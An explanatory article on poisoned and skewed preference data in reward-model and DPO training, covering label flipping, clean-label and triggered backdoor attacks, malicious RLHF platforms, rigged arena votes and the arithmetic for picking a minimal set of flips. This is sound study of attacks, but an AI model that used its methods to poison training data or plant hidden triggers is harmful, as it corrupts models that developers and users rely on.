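# Poisoned and Skewed Preference Data in Reward Model Training

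## What are preference datasets and reward models, and how can they be corrupted?

Image generators and chatbots get most of their abilities from training on enormous collections of pictures and text. This training carries little information about which of two acceptable outputs people would prefer, so developers later collect comparisons. They show a person two outputs for the same prompt and record which one the person picks. The prompt and its two outputs, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, form a preference pair, and a collection of pairs for training is a preference dataset. Developers usually train a reward model on this dataset. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number estimating how much people would like that output. Developers then use the number to select outputs or to train the generator further.

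Any flaw in the comparisons can be passed on in this way. An attacker may poison them, which means deliberately corrupting the training data to change what a model learns. The comparisons may also be skewed, or systematically tilted, because of who made them or what was being compared, even if nobody intended it.

For example, eyeglasses have no bearing on whether a portrait is good unless the prompt mentions them. A reward model that scores portraits higher for including glasses has learned a preference it should not have, and this can happen in several different ways.

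### One pair, from click to score

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app that collects people's preferences between generated images. The user types a prompt, sees two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the loser, and the user chooses again. Suppose a user asks for a portrait of an old fisherman. Image A shows him with glasses, image B shows him without, and the user clicks A.

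The click records that A won, but not why. A may have been sharper, or B may have had a mangled hand. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, point out that the two images in a pair often differ in style, visual flaws and faithfulness to the prompt at once, so a reward model can predict the clicks through shortcuts. Glasses could become a shortcut if they appear more often in winning images than in losing ones.

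To turn clicks into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry rule, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to image A for this prompt. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each image. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both images changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

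loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For example, if the half-trained reward model gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and the sigmoid of that is 0.62, so the predicted chance that A wins is 62%. The user chose A, so the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. The next training step raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient for each score has a magnitude of 0.38, the probability the model had assigned to B winning.

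Swapping the label so that the file lists B as the winner leaves the images and scores unchanged, but the loss becomes 0.97 and the push becomes 0.62 in the opposite direction. A flipped label therefore does more than cancel one correct label, and its push is stronger the more confident the reward model was in the correct answer.

In a real network, training on one pair also changes the scores of other images, because all images share the same weights. Suppose the images in every pair differ only in whether the person wears glasses, and the reward model has to learn only the bonus for wearing them. If glasses win half the pairs, the best-fitting bonus is zero. If they win 60%, it is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and at 90% it is 2.2. The bonus depends only on the win rate, so it is the same whether the 60% comes from honest taste or from an attacker who flipped one label in ten.

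### The image reward models that researchers study most

PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS (Human Preference Score) series come up often in research on image reward models. Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, on the clicks from their web app. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the model of that name on about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained HPS v2, a version of CLIP, on 645,090 choices. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built HPSv3 on a larger vision-language model, using 1.17 million comparisons.

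None of these models predicts human preferences very well, and neither do people. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore was 70.5% accurate, compared with 68.0% for human experts guessing strangers' choices and 56.8% for random guessing (ties earn partial credit). Because people disagree this often, the fact that a reviewer would have picked the other image is no sign of a bad label.

More preference data does not necessarily stop a reward model from relying on shortcuts. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with the general vision-language model it was built on. Training on preferences made the model about 10 points better at predicting human choices, but about 17 points worse on a test of matching captions to scenes with the same things in different arrangements.

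### What developers do with the scores

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of reward models at nearly every stage of an image generator's lifecycle.

It starts with the filtering of training data, before the generator exists. Ma and colleagues ran photographs from the internet through an automatic aesthetic scorer and kept the top 10% in each category, 57,759 images in all. That scorer learned from ratings of single images rather than from pairs, but it does the same job. If such a scorer favored glasses, the filtered data would overrepresent people who wear them.

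People also use reward models to rank finished systems. The HPS v2 benchmark, for example, compares image generators by their average score on 3,200 prompts. Any bias in the scores also biases the ranking, and a developer who tunes a generator to rank higher will pick up that bias without using the preference data.

A third use is best-of-n selection, which means generating n images for the same prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues found that human raters preferred PickScore's selections to the plain generator's images 71.4% of the time. The method needs no training, but according to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), each image takes about n times as much compute. A glasses bonus has no effect here unless at least one of the n images shows someone wearing glasses.

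Image generators usually start from random noise. Noise optimization adjusts this noise, keeping the generator's weights fixed, so that the resulting image scores higher. *ReNO* (2024) does this in fewer than 50 steps, taking 20 to 50 seconds per image. Unlike selection, which can only choose among existing images, noise optimization can change the image itself, including the glasses.

The fifth use changes the generator permanently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the generator to earn high scores, subject to a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

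maximize: average reward − β × KL(generator, original model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the generator near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

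They also give the exact solution, in which the ideal generator multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. So the penalty limits the effect of a false bonus but does not remove it. Other things being equal, the 0.41 points for glasses multiply the odds of glasses by 1.5 when β is 1, and by about 58 when β is 0.1.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare the outputs of competing models. They first removed careless voters and poor prompts. They then used the reward model to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev, which gained 69 points on Arena's Elo scale, a rating computed from blind head-to-head votes.

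The preference score was not enough by itself, however. When they optimized it alone, the score kept rising while the real quality of the images levelled off and then fell. They had to add checklists for following the prompt and vetoes against known exploits. One exploit was a drift toward photorealism, even for prompts that asked for a cartoon. This is the eyeglasses problem occurring in a real system without an attack.

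### The same pair for a language model

The steps are nearly the same for text. Developers give a language model the prompt "describe an old fisherman" and have it write two answers, one of which happens to mention his glasses. An annotator picks the better answer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and that developers either work from a fixed dataset or gather new pairs during training. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. The rule, the loss and the RLHF objective are the same as above.

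There is also a shorter way. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can be read backwards. If the reward determines the ideal generator, then a generator, compared with the model it started as, implies a reward:

r(answer) = β × log(generator's probability / original model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is impractical to compute. But the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores, and both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the generator and no separate reward model:

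loss = −log sigmoid(β × log-ratio of the chosen answer − β × log-ratio of the rejected answer)

where each log-ratio is the logarithm in the line before. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. At the start the generator and the original model are identical, both log-ratios are zero, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the answer with glasses and halves that of the other. With β at 0.1, the loss on this pair falls to 0.63. As with the reward model, the push from a pair is strongest where the current ordering contradicts the label, so the arithmetic of a flipped label carries over.

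*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF and the DPO family as branches of preference fine-tuning. For corrupted data, the practical difference is that DPO trains the generator directly on the bad pairs, so there is no separate reward model for an auditor to test first. The auditor can still calculate the implied scores by comparing the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to each response.

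Makers of image generators now use both branches. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 image generators in *The Alignment Illusion* and found no explicit report of preference training before May 2025. All five generators with technical reports published from August 2025 onward had used it.

### Where corruption gets in

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two outputs and a label. Any of these parts can be corrupted, with or without an attacker.

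| Part of the pair | Poisoning | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Somebody swaps chosen and rejected where the man without glasses won | Most of the annotators happen to like glasses on old men |
| Outputs | Somebody submits pairs in which the better image always has glasses | The stronger of two generators happens to draw glasses more often |
| Prompt | Somebody plants pairs with glasses only under prompts about old people | Many prompts ask for librarians, so images that follow the prompt well tend to include glasses |

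The right-hand column is easier to overlook because every label in it may be sincere. Prompts are one example. Wu, Hao and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove style words from user-written prompts before building HPS v2, because those words were heavily skewed toward certain styles.

Poisoning and skew have different origins but can have the same effect. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during the training stage, so skew that arises without an adversary is not poisoning. The fitted bonus can be 0.41 points in either case. The labels don't always show which one occurred, either. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences have no correct answer to check against, so even someone screening the data by hand may mistake a poisoned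 label for an unusual taste. The two still call for different responses, because vetting contributors may keep an attacker out but does nothing about a sincere taste that most contributors share.

Attacks differ in what the attacker can change. In label flipping, the attacker swaps the chosen and rejected labels in existing pairs and changes nothing else. Wu, Wang and colleagues study this attack, with an attacker who has a fixed budget of flips and wants to promote or demote some target. NIST uses the term "label flipping" more loosely, to include new training examples with false labels. A planted pair is one that the attacker made and added to the dataset. Flipping is limited by the existing pairs, so if few of them differ in whether someone wears glasses, there is little to flip. An attacker who plants pairs can add as many fishermen with glasses as they manage to get into the dataset.

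An attacker who plants preference data does not always control the label. Duan and colleagues distinguish a label-controlled attacker, who supplies both the image pair and its label, from a clean-label attacker, who supplies only the images and leaves the choice to honest annotators. The clean-label attacker changes a good image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, then pairs it with a visibly worse image. For example, annotators see a good portrait of a man without glasses and choose it. But the network that extracts features for the reward model produces nearly the features of a man with glasses, so the reward model learns to reward those features. However, the attacker must know which network the reward model uses. NIST describes a similar trade-off for clean-label attacks with triggers, which usually need more poisoned examples but assume more realistic access.

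The last difference is when the effect appears. A general effect would raise the score of every portrait with glasses. A triggered effect, which NIST calls a backdoor, appears only when the prompt contains a word, or belongs to a type, that the attacker chose. On other prompts, the reward model behaves normally. Duan and colleagues used glasses as one of their test cases, with prompts about old people as the trigger. Two reward models trained on clean data scored the image with glasses higher in 51% and 54% of test pairs, which is close to chance. After the researchers poisoned 2% of the training data, the figures were 90% and 89%.

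An effect like that can go undetected in a test of average accuracy, because most test prompts don't trigger it. NIST points out that cruder poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, usually shows up in standard performance measures.

An effect that appears only under certain prompts can also arise without an attack. Ordinary pictures could easily link glasses with old age, and a reward model trained on them might give the bonus only to old people. NIST cites a more general result that, without some assumption about how the attacker works, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

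## Who can tamper with preference data, and has it happened?

There is no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a real preference dataset. Researchers have shown in experiments that such poisoning would work, but each demonstration assumes the attacker already has some kind of access. The risk depends on who has that access in practice.

The number of possible targets has grown. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image generators released since mid-2023. Five report no preference training, and four disclose too little to tell. The five that do report it are Qwen-Image, Z-Image Turbo, Seedream 4.0, HunyuanImage 3.0 and LongCat-Image, all from Chinese companies. Four of them name their methods, and all four combine DPO with reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues conclude that the practice has become standard. That is plausible, but the four unclear cases include Google's Gemini 3 Pro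 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, so the evidence comes from only part of the industry.

Attackers also have a reason to target preference data, because the effects of poisoning an earlier training stage may not survive preference training. Duan and colleagues corrupted Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when a prompt mentioned a joker. They then trained it on clean preference data, and the effect gradually faded.

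### How developers get their preference data

Duan and colleagues examine five stages of data acquisition. Developers source comparisons from large crowds of workers. Annotation platforms control quality with test questions and a trust score for each worker. Some developers use a vision-language model as the judge instead of people. Developers then use the preferences for DPO, to train a reward model, or both, often starting from publicly available networks. They also filter the data, for example to keep pairs with a clear winner and a well-written prompt.

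The clean-label attack by Duan and colleagues, in which honest annotators label doctored images, should get past most of these checks. The annotators answer truthfully, so test questions don't expose them, and each pair has an obvious winner, so the filters should not drop it. Duan and colleagues did not test whether an AI judge would also choose the doctored image. They state that their threat model assumes the attacker has access to the annotation workforce, which they could not verify.

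A clean-label attacker also has to supply images, and crowd workers normally supply only labels. Duan and colleagues trained on about 44,900 comparisons released by Rapidata, an annotation company. The images in that dataset came from Flux 2 Pro and 18 other generators, and the annotators only scored them. In Pick-a-Pic, the web app generates the images. So the realistic clean-label attacker is whoever assembles the pairs, such as an employee, a vendor or the uploader of a dataset.

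### Paid annotators and app users

A paid annotator who wanted to promote glasses could pick the image with glasses each time without knowing anything about the reward model. The main obstacle is other annotators. According to Rapidata's *Understanding the Results*, the company scores each worker on tasks with known answers, and clients can use these scores to give reliable workers more weight. Rapidata's *Job Definition Parameters* says clients can also have the system collect responses until the workers reach a consensus, and the same scores determine the level of confidence in that consensus. Under these rules, the other workers will usually outvote a single dishonest one.

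A coordinated group might escape detection by answering the test tasks correctly, earning high scores, and lying only when a portrait with glasses came up. Tasks with known answers can help identify careless workers, but they can't be used to check whether someone is honest about their taste.

Users of a public web app have more control, because they also write the prompts. Someone could type many prompts about old people into an app like Pick-a-Pic and pick the image with glasses whenever only one of the two had them. Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord account, monitored the activity logs, and banned users who judged images implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. They also capped each user at 1,000 interactions, but sometimes raised the cap.

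Those checks would slow an attacker down, but perhaps not by much. PickScore's training set had 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of their data. The same share of PickScore's set is about 11,700 examples, which a dozen accounts could produce at the original cap. This estimate favors the attacker, because Duan and colleagues made every poisoned pair to order, whereas an app user has to wait for the right images to appear.

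Kirstain and colleagues also gave each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred, so a hundred votes on one prompt count about as much as one vote on a unique prompt. They did this to avoid overfitting, but it would also force an attacker to keep inventing prompts.

### Rigged votes on public arenas

Voters on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, write the prompt and pick the winner. They can't choose which models answer, and they see the models' names only after voting, so anyone who wants to promote a particular model must first recognize its answers.

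Attackers can easily identify which model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers trained simple classifiers on the words in each answer. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognized most target models with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated the attack offline, using about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a top-five model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 rigged votes. Because the target model rarely comes up, casting the 3,127 votes needed to lift the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 206,000 prompts.

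In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to waste fewer prompts. Arena fits all the ratings together with the Bradley-Terry rule, so a vote between two other models can still affect the target's position. For example, an attacker can vote against the model ranked one place above the target. They could improve a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes by identifying every model and rigging every vote. This study was also an offline simulation.

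Both teams warned Arena in 2024. The site already had bot detection and rate limits, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. By early 2025 it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The first team estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Requiring attackers to use a new prompt for every vote would add about $2.20 per vote. But the researchers accepted that no defence would stop someone with enough money to hire many real people.

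Model developers have a motive to rig votes, since a high rank is good publicity. They can do it more easily than outsiders, because they can log everything their own model writes and check Arena's responses against the log. Bettors with no connection to an AI company could also profit from rigged votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a Polymarket bet that will pay out according to which company's model leads Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026.

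### Do arena votes train reward models?

For image models, they do, as in the reward model that Ban and colleagues built.

The evidence for language models is less direct. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the company publishes part of its data and gives conversation data to developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. The site, then called LMArena, told users that it might share their conversations and votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues calculated that 61.4% of Arena's data had gone to providers of proprietary models, and found that adding such data to fine-tuning raised a model's win rate. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the result does not show that the developers trained reward models on the votes.

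Votes can also affect a reward model through Arena's ratings. *CHARM* (2025) uses these ratings to correct reward models that systematically overrate certain language models' answers. If someone had rigged the ratings, the correction would introduce that error into the reward model.

Still, a ranking is much easier to change than a reward model. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM could change the top-ranked model by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. Two nearly tied models can swap places after a tiny change, but a reward model fits its scores to the whole dataset. A few hundred rigged votes among the 5 million that Ban and colleagues used would barely affect their reward model unless they were concentrated on a rare kind of prompt. Poisoning 2% of that dataset would take 100,000 votes.

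The two attacks also have different effects. Votes for one language model's answers would train a reward model to score that model's style higher. To promote glasses, an attacker would have to vote for images with glasses, whichever model generated them. Someone who rigs votes to win a bet may not care about reward models, but the votes would end up in the same dataset.

### Uploaders and vendors

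Whoever uploads an open preference dataset can change the prompts, the outputs and the labels. They don't need to know anything about the reward model, unless they want to use doctored images. They do need someone to download the dataset, and the only checks they face are those the downloader decides to run. Developers do use other people's preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, trained reward models on the open datasets Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference to compare them with its own. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with either dataset.

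A vendor has similar power over the data it sells. It can influence who answers, how it combines their answers into a label, and in some cases which pairs they see. It could flip labels even if every worker was honest.

A client could ask other people to relabel a sample, but this is a weak check on a small attack. Suppose new annotators agree with honest labels 68% of the time, which is about the accuracy of the human experts on Pick-a-Pic. If the vendor flips 2% of the labels, agreement falls by about 0.7 points, to 67.3%. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, chance typically moves the figure by about 1.5 points. The threat of losing clients probably deters a vendor more than any such test, but an anonymous uploader doesn't face that threat.

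### A training platform that flips labels

A dishonest training platform can also tamper with a developer's clean dataset. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a training service, or a tampered copy of an open-source tool, that changes the data before using it. Open-source RLHF tools are widely used, and one of them, TRL, had over 8 million downloads by January 2025.

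In this attack, the platform runs a classifier over the user's preference pairs to find any that concern the attacker's topic. If it finds any, it flips the labels on some or all of them, then trains the model as usual. If it finds none, it trains the model on the unaltered data. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance who the users are or which models they will bring.

In the experiment, the user wanted to make a language model less hateful. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Their classifier marked 25% of the pairs as containing hate speech based on gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age. They then flipped different shares of those pairs and trained two small reward models.

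| Share of hate-speech pairs flipped | Share of all pairs flipped | Accuracy of DistilBERT reward model | Accuracy of GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | about 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | about 12% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | about 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

A user who saw 64% or 66% instead of about 66% would have little reason to be suspicious, especially without a clean run to compare it with.

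Entezami and Naseh also found that the poisoned reward models gave higher scores to a separate set of texts related to hate speech. They infer that these models were more likely to encourage such text, but higher scores alone don't show this, because a reward model's preferences depend only on the differences between its scores.

The test of the full pipeline is more informative. Entezami and Naseh trained three sizes of GPT-2 with the reward models and scored all the outputs with the same clean reward model. The outputs generally scored lower after poisoned training, especially when the platform had flipped every relevant pair, though the pattern varied between models. The largest GPT-2 had only 762 million parameters, no people judged the outputs, and the clean reward model was right only about two-thirds of the time. So the study shows that such a platform could interfere with training,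 but not how much more hateful a modern chatbot would become.

The best protection is probably for users to check the platform from outside. They still have their original data, so they can train a small reward model elsewhere and compare it with the platform's on pairs about sensitive topics. If the tool is open source, they can also read the code, but Entezami and Naseh point out that many users would struggle to assess it.

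### Claims and near misses

The researchers ran all of these experiments on their own copies of the data. Duan and colleagues report no real incident, and Entezami and Naseh identify no platform that flips labels. Arena said in the 2025 study of its leaderboard that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have rigged Arena votes with a script and profited from bets on the result. The site's operators disputed that the script could have worked, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

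There is better evidence of fraud on other platforms. Castle reports that a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026, before Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved it down to fourth. By then the prediction market Kalshi had paid people who had bet on it reaching number one. Nobody has shown that bettors bought the streams. But Arena votes offer the same opportunity for fraud, so rigged votes are probably the most likely way for deliberate corruption to enter a preference dataset.

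The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that preference data is safe. A flipped label looks like an unusual preference, and a company that discovers poisoning in a private dataset may not announce it. However, an attacker outside the company has to get enough pairs into the right dataset and past its filters, then wait for someone to train on it, and the published experiments skip most of those steps.

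## How can a few changed labels alter what a model produces?

A few changed labels can have a large effect on an attribute of a model's output when only a small part of the dataset is relevant to that attribute. The reward model learns a slight preference from those labels, and RLHF then amplifies it.

Take 100 preference pairs in which the two portraits differ only in whether the person wears glasses, and in which glasses win 50 times. An attacker flips ten of the labels that went against glasses, so glasses now win 60 to 40. This is the 60% case from earlier: the bonus rises from zero to 0.405 points. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, the ideal generator multiplies the odds of glasses by:

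e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58

If the original generator drew glasses in half of its portraits, the trained one draws them in 98%. A β of 0.1 is not extreme. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) used it in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* to train language models with DPO, which in theory has the same optimum.

| Labels flipped, out of 100 | Pairs that glasses win | Portraits with glasses, β = 1 | Portraits with glasses, β = 0.1 |
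|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 5 | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 98% |

When β is 1, this generator draws glasses exactly as often as they win comparisons. When β is 0.1, it raises the odds to the tenth power, so if glasses win 60% of comparisons, it draws them about 98% of the time.

Suppose these 100 pairs are part of a dataset of 10,000, and the other 9,900 carry no information about glasses. The attacker has then changed 0.1% of the labels.

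The effect also depends on how often the original generator drew glasses, because training multiplies those odds. If 1% of its portraits had glasses, the same ten flips would raise the share to 37%, but they would have no effect if it never drew glasses.

The same arithmetic magnifies chance imbalances in the labels, even without an attacker. If 100 people with no preference about glasses judged one pair each, they would split 55 to 45 or more unevenly over a third of the time. A 55 to 45 split is enough to move the generator's share up to 88% or down to 12%, depending on its direction.

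### Why real training falls short of this

The example assumes that nothing else in the dataset bears on glasses. If another 2,000 pairs also differed in glasses and split evenly, the same ten flips would leave glasses preferred in 1,060 pairs and rejected in 1,040. The bonus would fall to 0.019, and the generator's share of portraits with glasses would rise from 50% to only 55%. The effect depends on the number of flips relative to the number of pairs that carry information about the attribute, so an attacker can most easily shift an attribute that rarely differs within honest pairs.

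It also assumes that the two images in a pair are otherwise identical. In real pairs, the image with glasses may have lost because it was blurry. Flipping that label rewards blur as well as glasses, and the thousands of unaltered pairs in which sharp images win will weaken the flip's effect.

Finally, the example assumes that both stages of training reach their optimum. In practice, developers often stop early or penalize large weights, which keeps the bonus closer to zero. Reinforcement learning runs for a limited number of steps, so the generator may stop well before multiplying the odds by 58. A network also spreads what it learns from a pair over weights that affect many features, which may weaken the effect on glasses or extend it to sunglasses and monocles.

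### What one flip does to the loss

An attacker who wants to use few flips needs to know what each one will do. The Bradley-Terry loss makes this unusually easy to work out. Let z be the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is −log sigmoid(z), and after a flip it is −log sigmoid(−z). Since sigmoid(z) / sigmoid(−z) = e^z, the change is:

loss after − loss before = log sigmoid(z) − log sigmoid(−z) = z

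Flipping a label therefore adds exactly the score difference to the loss. In the earlier fisherman example, the scores differed by 0.5, so flipping the label raised the loss from 0.47 to 0.97.

This holds for any reward model. A linear reward model has a further property. It describes each output by a fixed list of features, such as the presence of glasses or the sharpness of the image, and its score is the weighted sum of those features:

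r(output) = w · features(output)

z = w · d, where d = features(chosen) − features(rejected)

A flip therefore adds w · d to the loss. The gradient of that term with respect to the weights is d, whatever the weights are. The attacker can compute d for every pair before training, and the effects of several flips on the gradient add up.

In the glasses example, the attacker wants the reward model's only weight to be 0.405. With that weight, the model predicts that glasses will win 60 of the 100 pairs, but they won only 50 in the clean data. The gradient of the total loss at that weight is therefore 60 − 50 = 10, and training on clean data would push the weight back down. Flipping the label on a pair that glasses had lost reduces the gradient by 1, so after ten flips it is zero and training settles at 0.405.

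### The first experiments, in 2023 and 2024

Early attacks on language models used simple rules to pick labels instead of this calculation. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used only label flipping to try to make a chatbot write longer answers without making it noticeably less safe. Longer answers cost users more because commercial providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word.

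Their method, RankPoison, first finds the pairs in which the shorter answer won. From these it keeps pairs whose two answers get nearly equal scores from a clean reward model, enough to make up 25% of the whole dataset. By the identity above, flipping a label when z is close to zero hardly changes the loss, so it should do little damage to what the reward model learns about safety. From the remaining pairs, RankPoison flips those with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the whole dataset.

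Wang and colleagues applied this to the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with about 330,000 preference pairs. They trained a reward model and then a chatbot, both starting from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. For comparison, they also flipped randomly chosen pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

| | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
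| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean chatbot's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Test pairs in which the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Accuracy of the reward model on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

In the third row, the reward model trained on clean labels leaned toward shorter answers. With RankPoison, it preferred the longer answer in about 50% of the test pairs, so it showed no overall preference for long answers. The chatbot's answers still grew by 36%. The attack may have worked largely by removing the preference for shorter answers that had kept them short.

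As a side effect, the attack raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%. Without the filter for nearly equal scores, answers averaged 116 tokens, but 16.7% of them were harmful. An attacker can therefore choose between a stronger attack and a lower risk of being noticed.

A stylistic target produced a much larger change. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in favor of answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the chatbot's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. If these figures are shares of answers, the odds rose about 190-fold, more than in the idealized glasses example, but the attacker changed 5% of all labels rather than 0.1%.

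They also tried to confine the longer answers to questions containing the word "How". The poisoned chatbot wrote a longer answer than the clean one for 70% of those questions, but also for 54% of the others, so the effect was not fully confined. On questions containing "How", the reward model's safety accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. A developer who tested those questions separately could have spotted the drop.

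RankPoison needs access to the whole dataset, which an individual annotator would not have, but it does not need the developer's own reward model. When Wang and colleagues used a public harmfulness classifier for the filter instead, answers averaged 91 tokens. With only 1% of labels flipped, RankPoison no longer clearly outperformed random flips.

### Promoting a single answer

Wu and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who could flip up to a fixed number of preference labels. They tried to make the reward model score one chosen output above or below the alternatives. To make the task hard, they tried to promote the output that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest.

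Wu and colleagues' simplest method ranks preference pairs by how close their outputs are to a target output. To promote the target, the attacker flips the labels of pairs whose losing output is closest to it, and to demote it, those whose winning output is closest. Closeness can be measured by the outputs' features or by their scores from a clean reward model. A more elaborate method treats labels as continuous numbers and estimates how changing each one would alter the trained reward model. That calculation took too much computation for a language model, so they used only the ranking methods there.

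On a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs, flipping 0.3% of the labels (roughly 90) was enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time in both directions. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed.

The result depends heavily on the dataset, which covers a limited set of prompts and answers, so the same or nearly the same answer appears in many pairs. The attacker can flip labels on many near-copies of the target, and each flip pushes the same score in the same direction. In the glasses example, the 90 flips are a tiny share of the dataset but may be a large share of the pairs that affect the target's score. A dataset with more varied answers would have fewer such pairs.

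Wu and colleagues also found that the preference carried over to a chatbot trained with the poisoned reward model. They picked a target response at random. Without poisoning, the chatbot gave that response less than 1% of the time.

| Labels flipped | Chatbot gives the target response |
|---|---|
| 1% | 93% |
| 3% | 93.5% |
| 5% | 99% |

These language-model figures come from a single run because of the computing required. They measure only whether the chatbot gives one chosen response, which is much narrower than a general change in behavior.

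Results in other settings varied widely. Each of these experiments used five independent runs:

| Setting | Result of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|
| Hopper, a simulated robot | Over 60% success with 5% of labels flipped, about 90% with 10% |
| Reacher and Walker, two other simulated robots | Just over 50% with 10% flipped |
| Atari games, with images as input | Nearly 50% with 5% flipped |
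| Amazon product reviews, neural reward model | 60–70% with 1% flipped, 100% with 5% |
| Amazon product reviews, linear reward model | 100% with 10% flipped |

In the robot and Atari experiments, an attacker who knew only part of the data did somewhat worse, but success fell slowly as the attacker knew less of it. In the robot experiments, not knowing the reward model's architecture made little difference. These results make the attack more realistic than it would be if it required full access, although Wu and colleagues did not repeat these tests on the language model.

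The 0.3% figure applies to an especially vulnerable dataset. A robot controller could resist much of an attack more than 30 times as large.

### Calculating which labels to flip

Recent theoretical work uses the fixed gradient shifts described above instead of rules of thumb. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study DPO on a fixed dataset and assume a log-linear generator, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term that makes the probabilities sum to one. Flipping a label then shifts the DPO gradient by β times the feature difference d, again regardless of the current weights.

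The attacker begins by choosing the weights that the generator should end up with. The next step is to compute g, the gradient of the clean loss at those weights, which measures how strongly honest data would push the generator away from them. The attacker then looks for the smallest set of flips whose shifts cancel that push:

sum of the shifts of the flipped pairs = −g

In the glasses example, g was 10 and every useful flip contributed −1, so any ten of them would work. The choice is harder with hundreds of features, because a flip that favors glasses may also favor blur, and the attacker then needs other flips to cancel the effect on blur. Each label can only stay or flip, and there may be no combination that works. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

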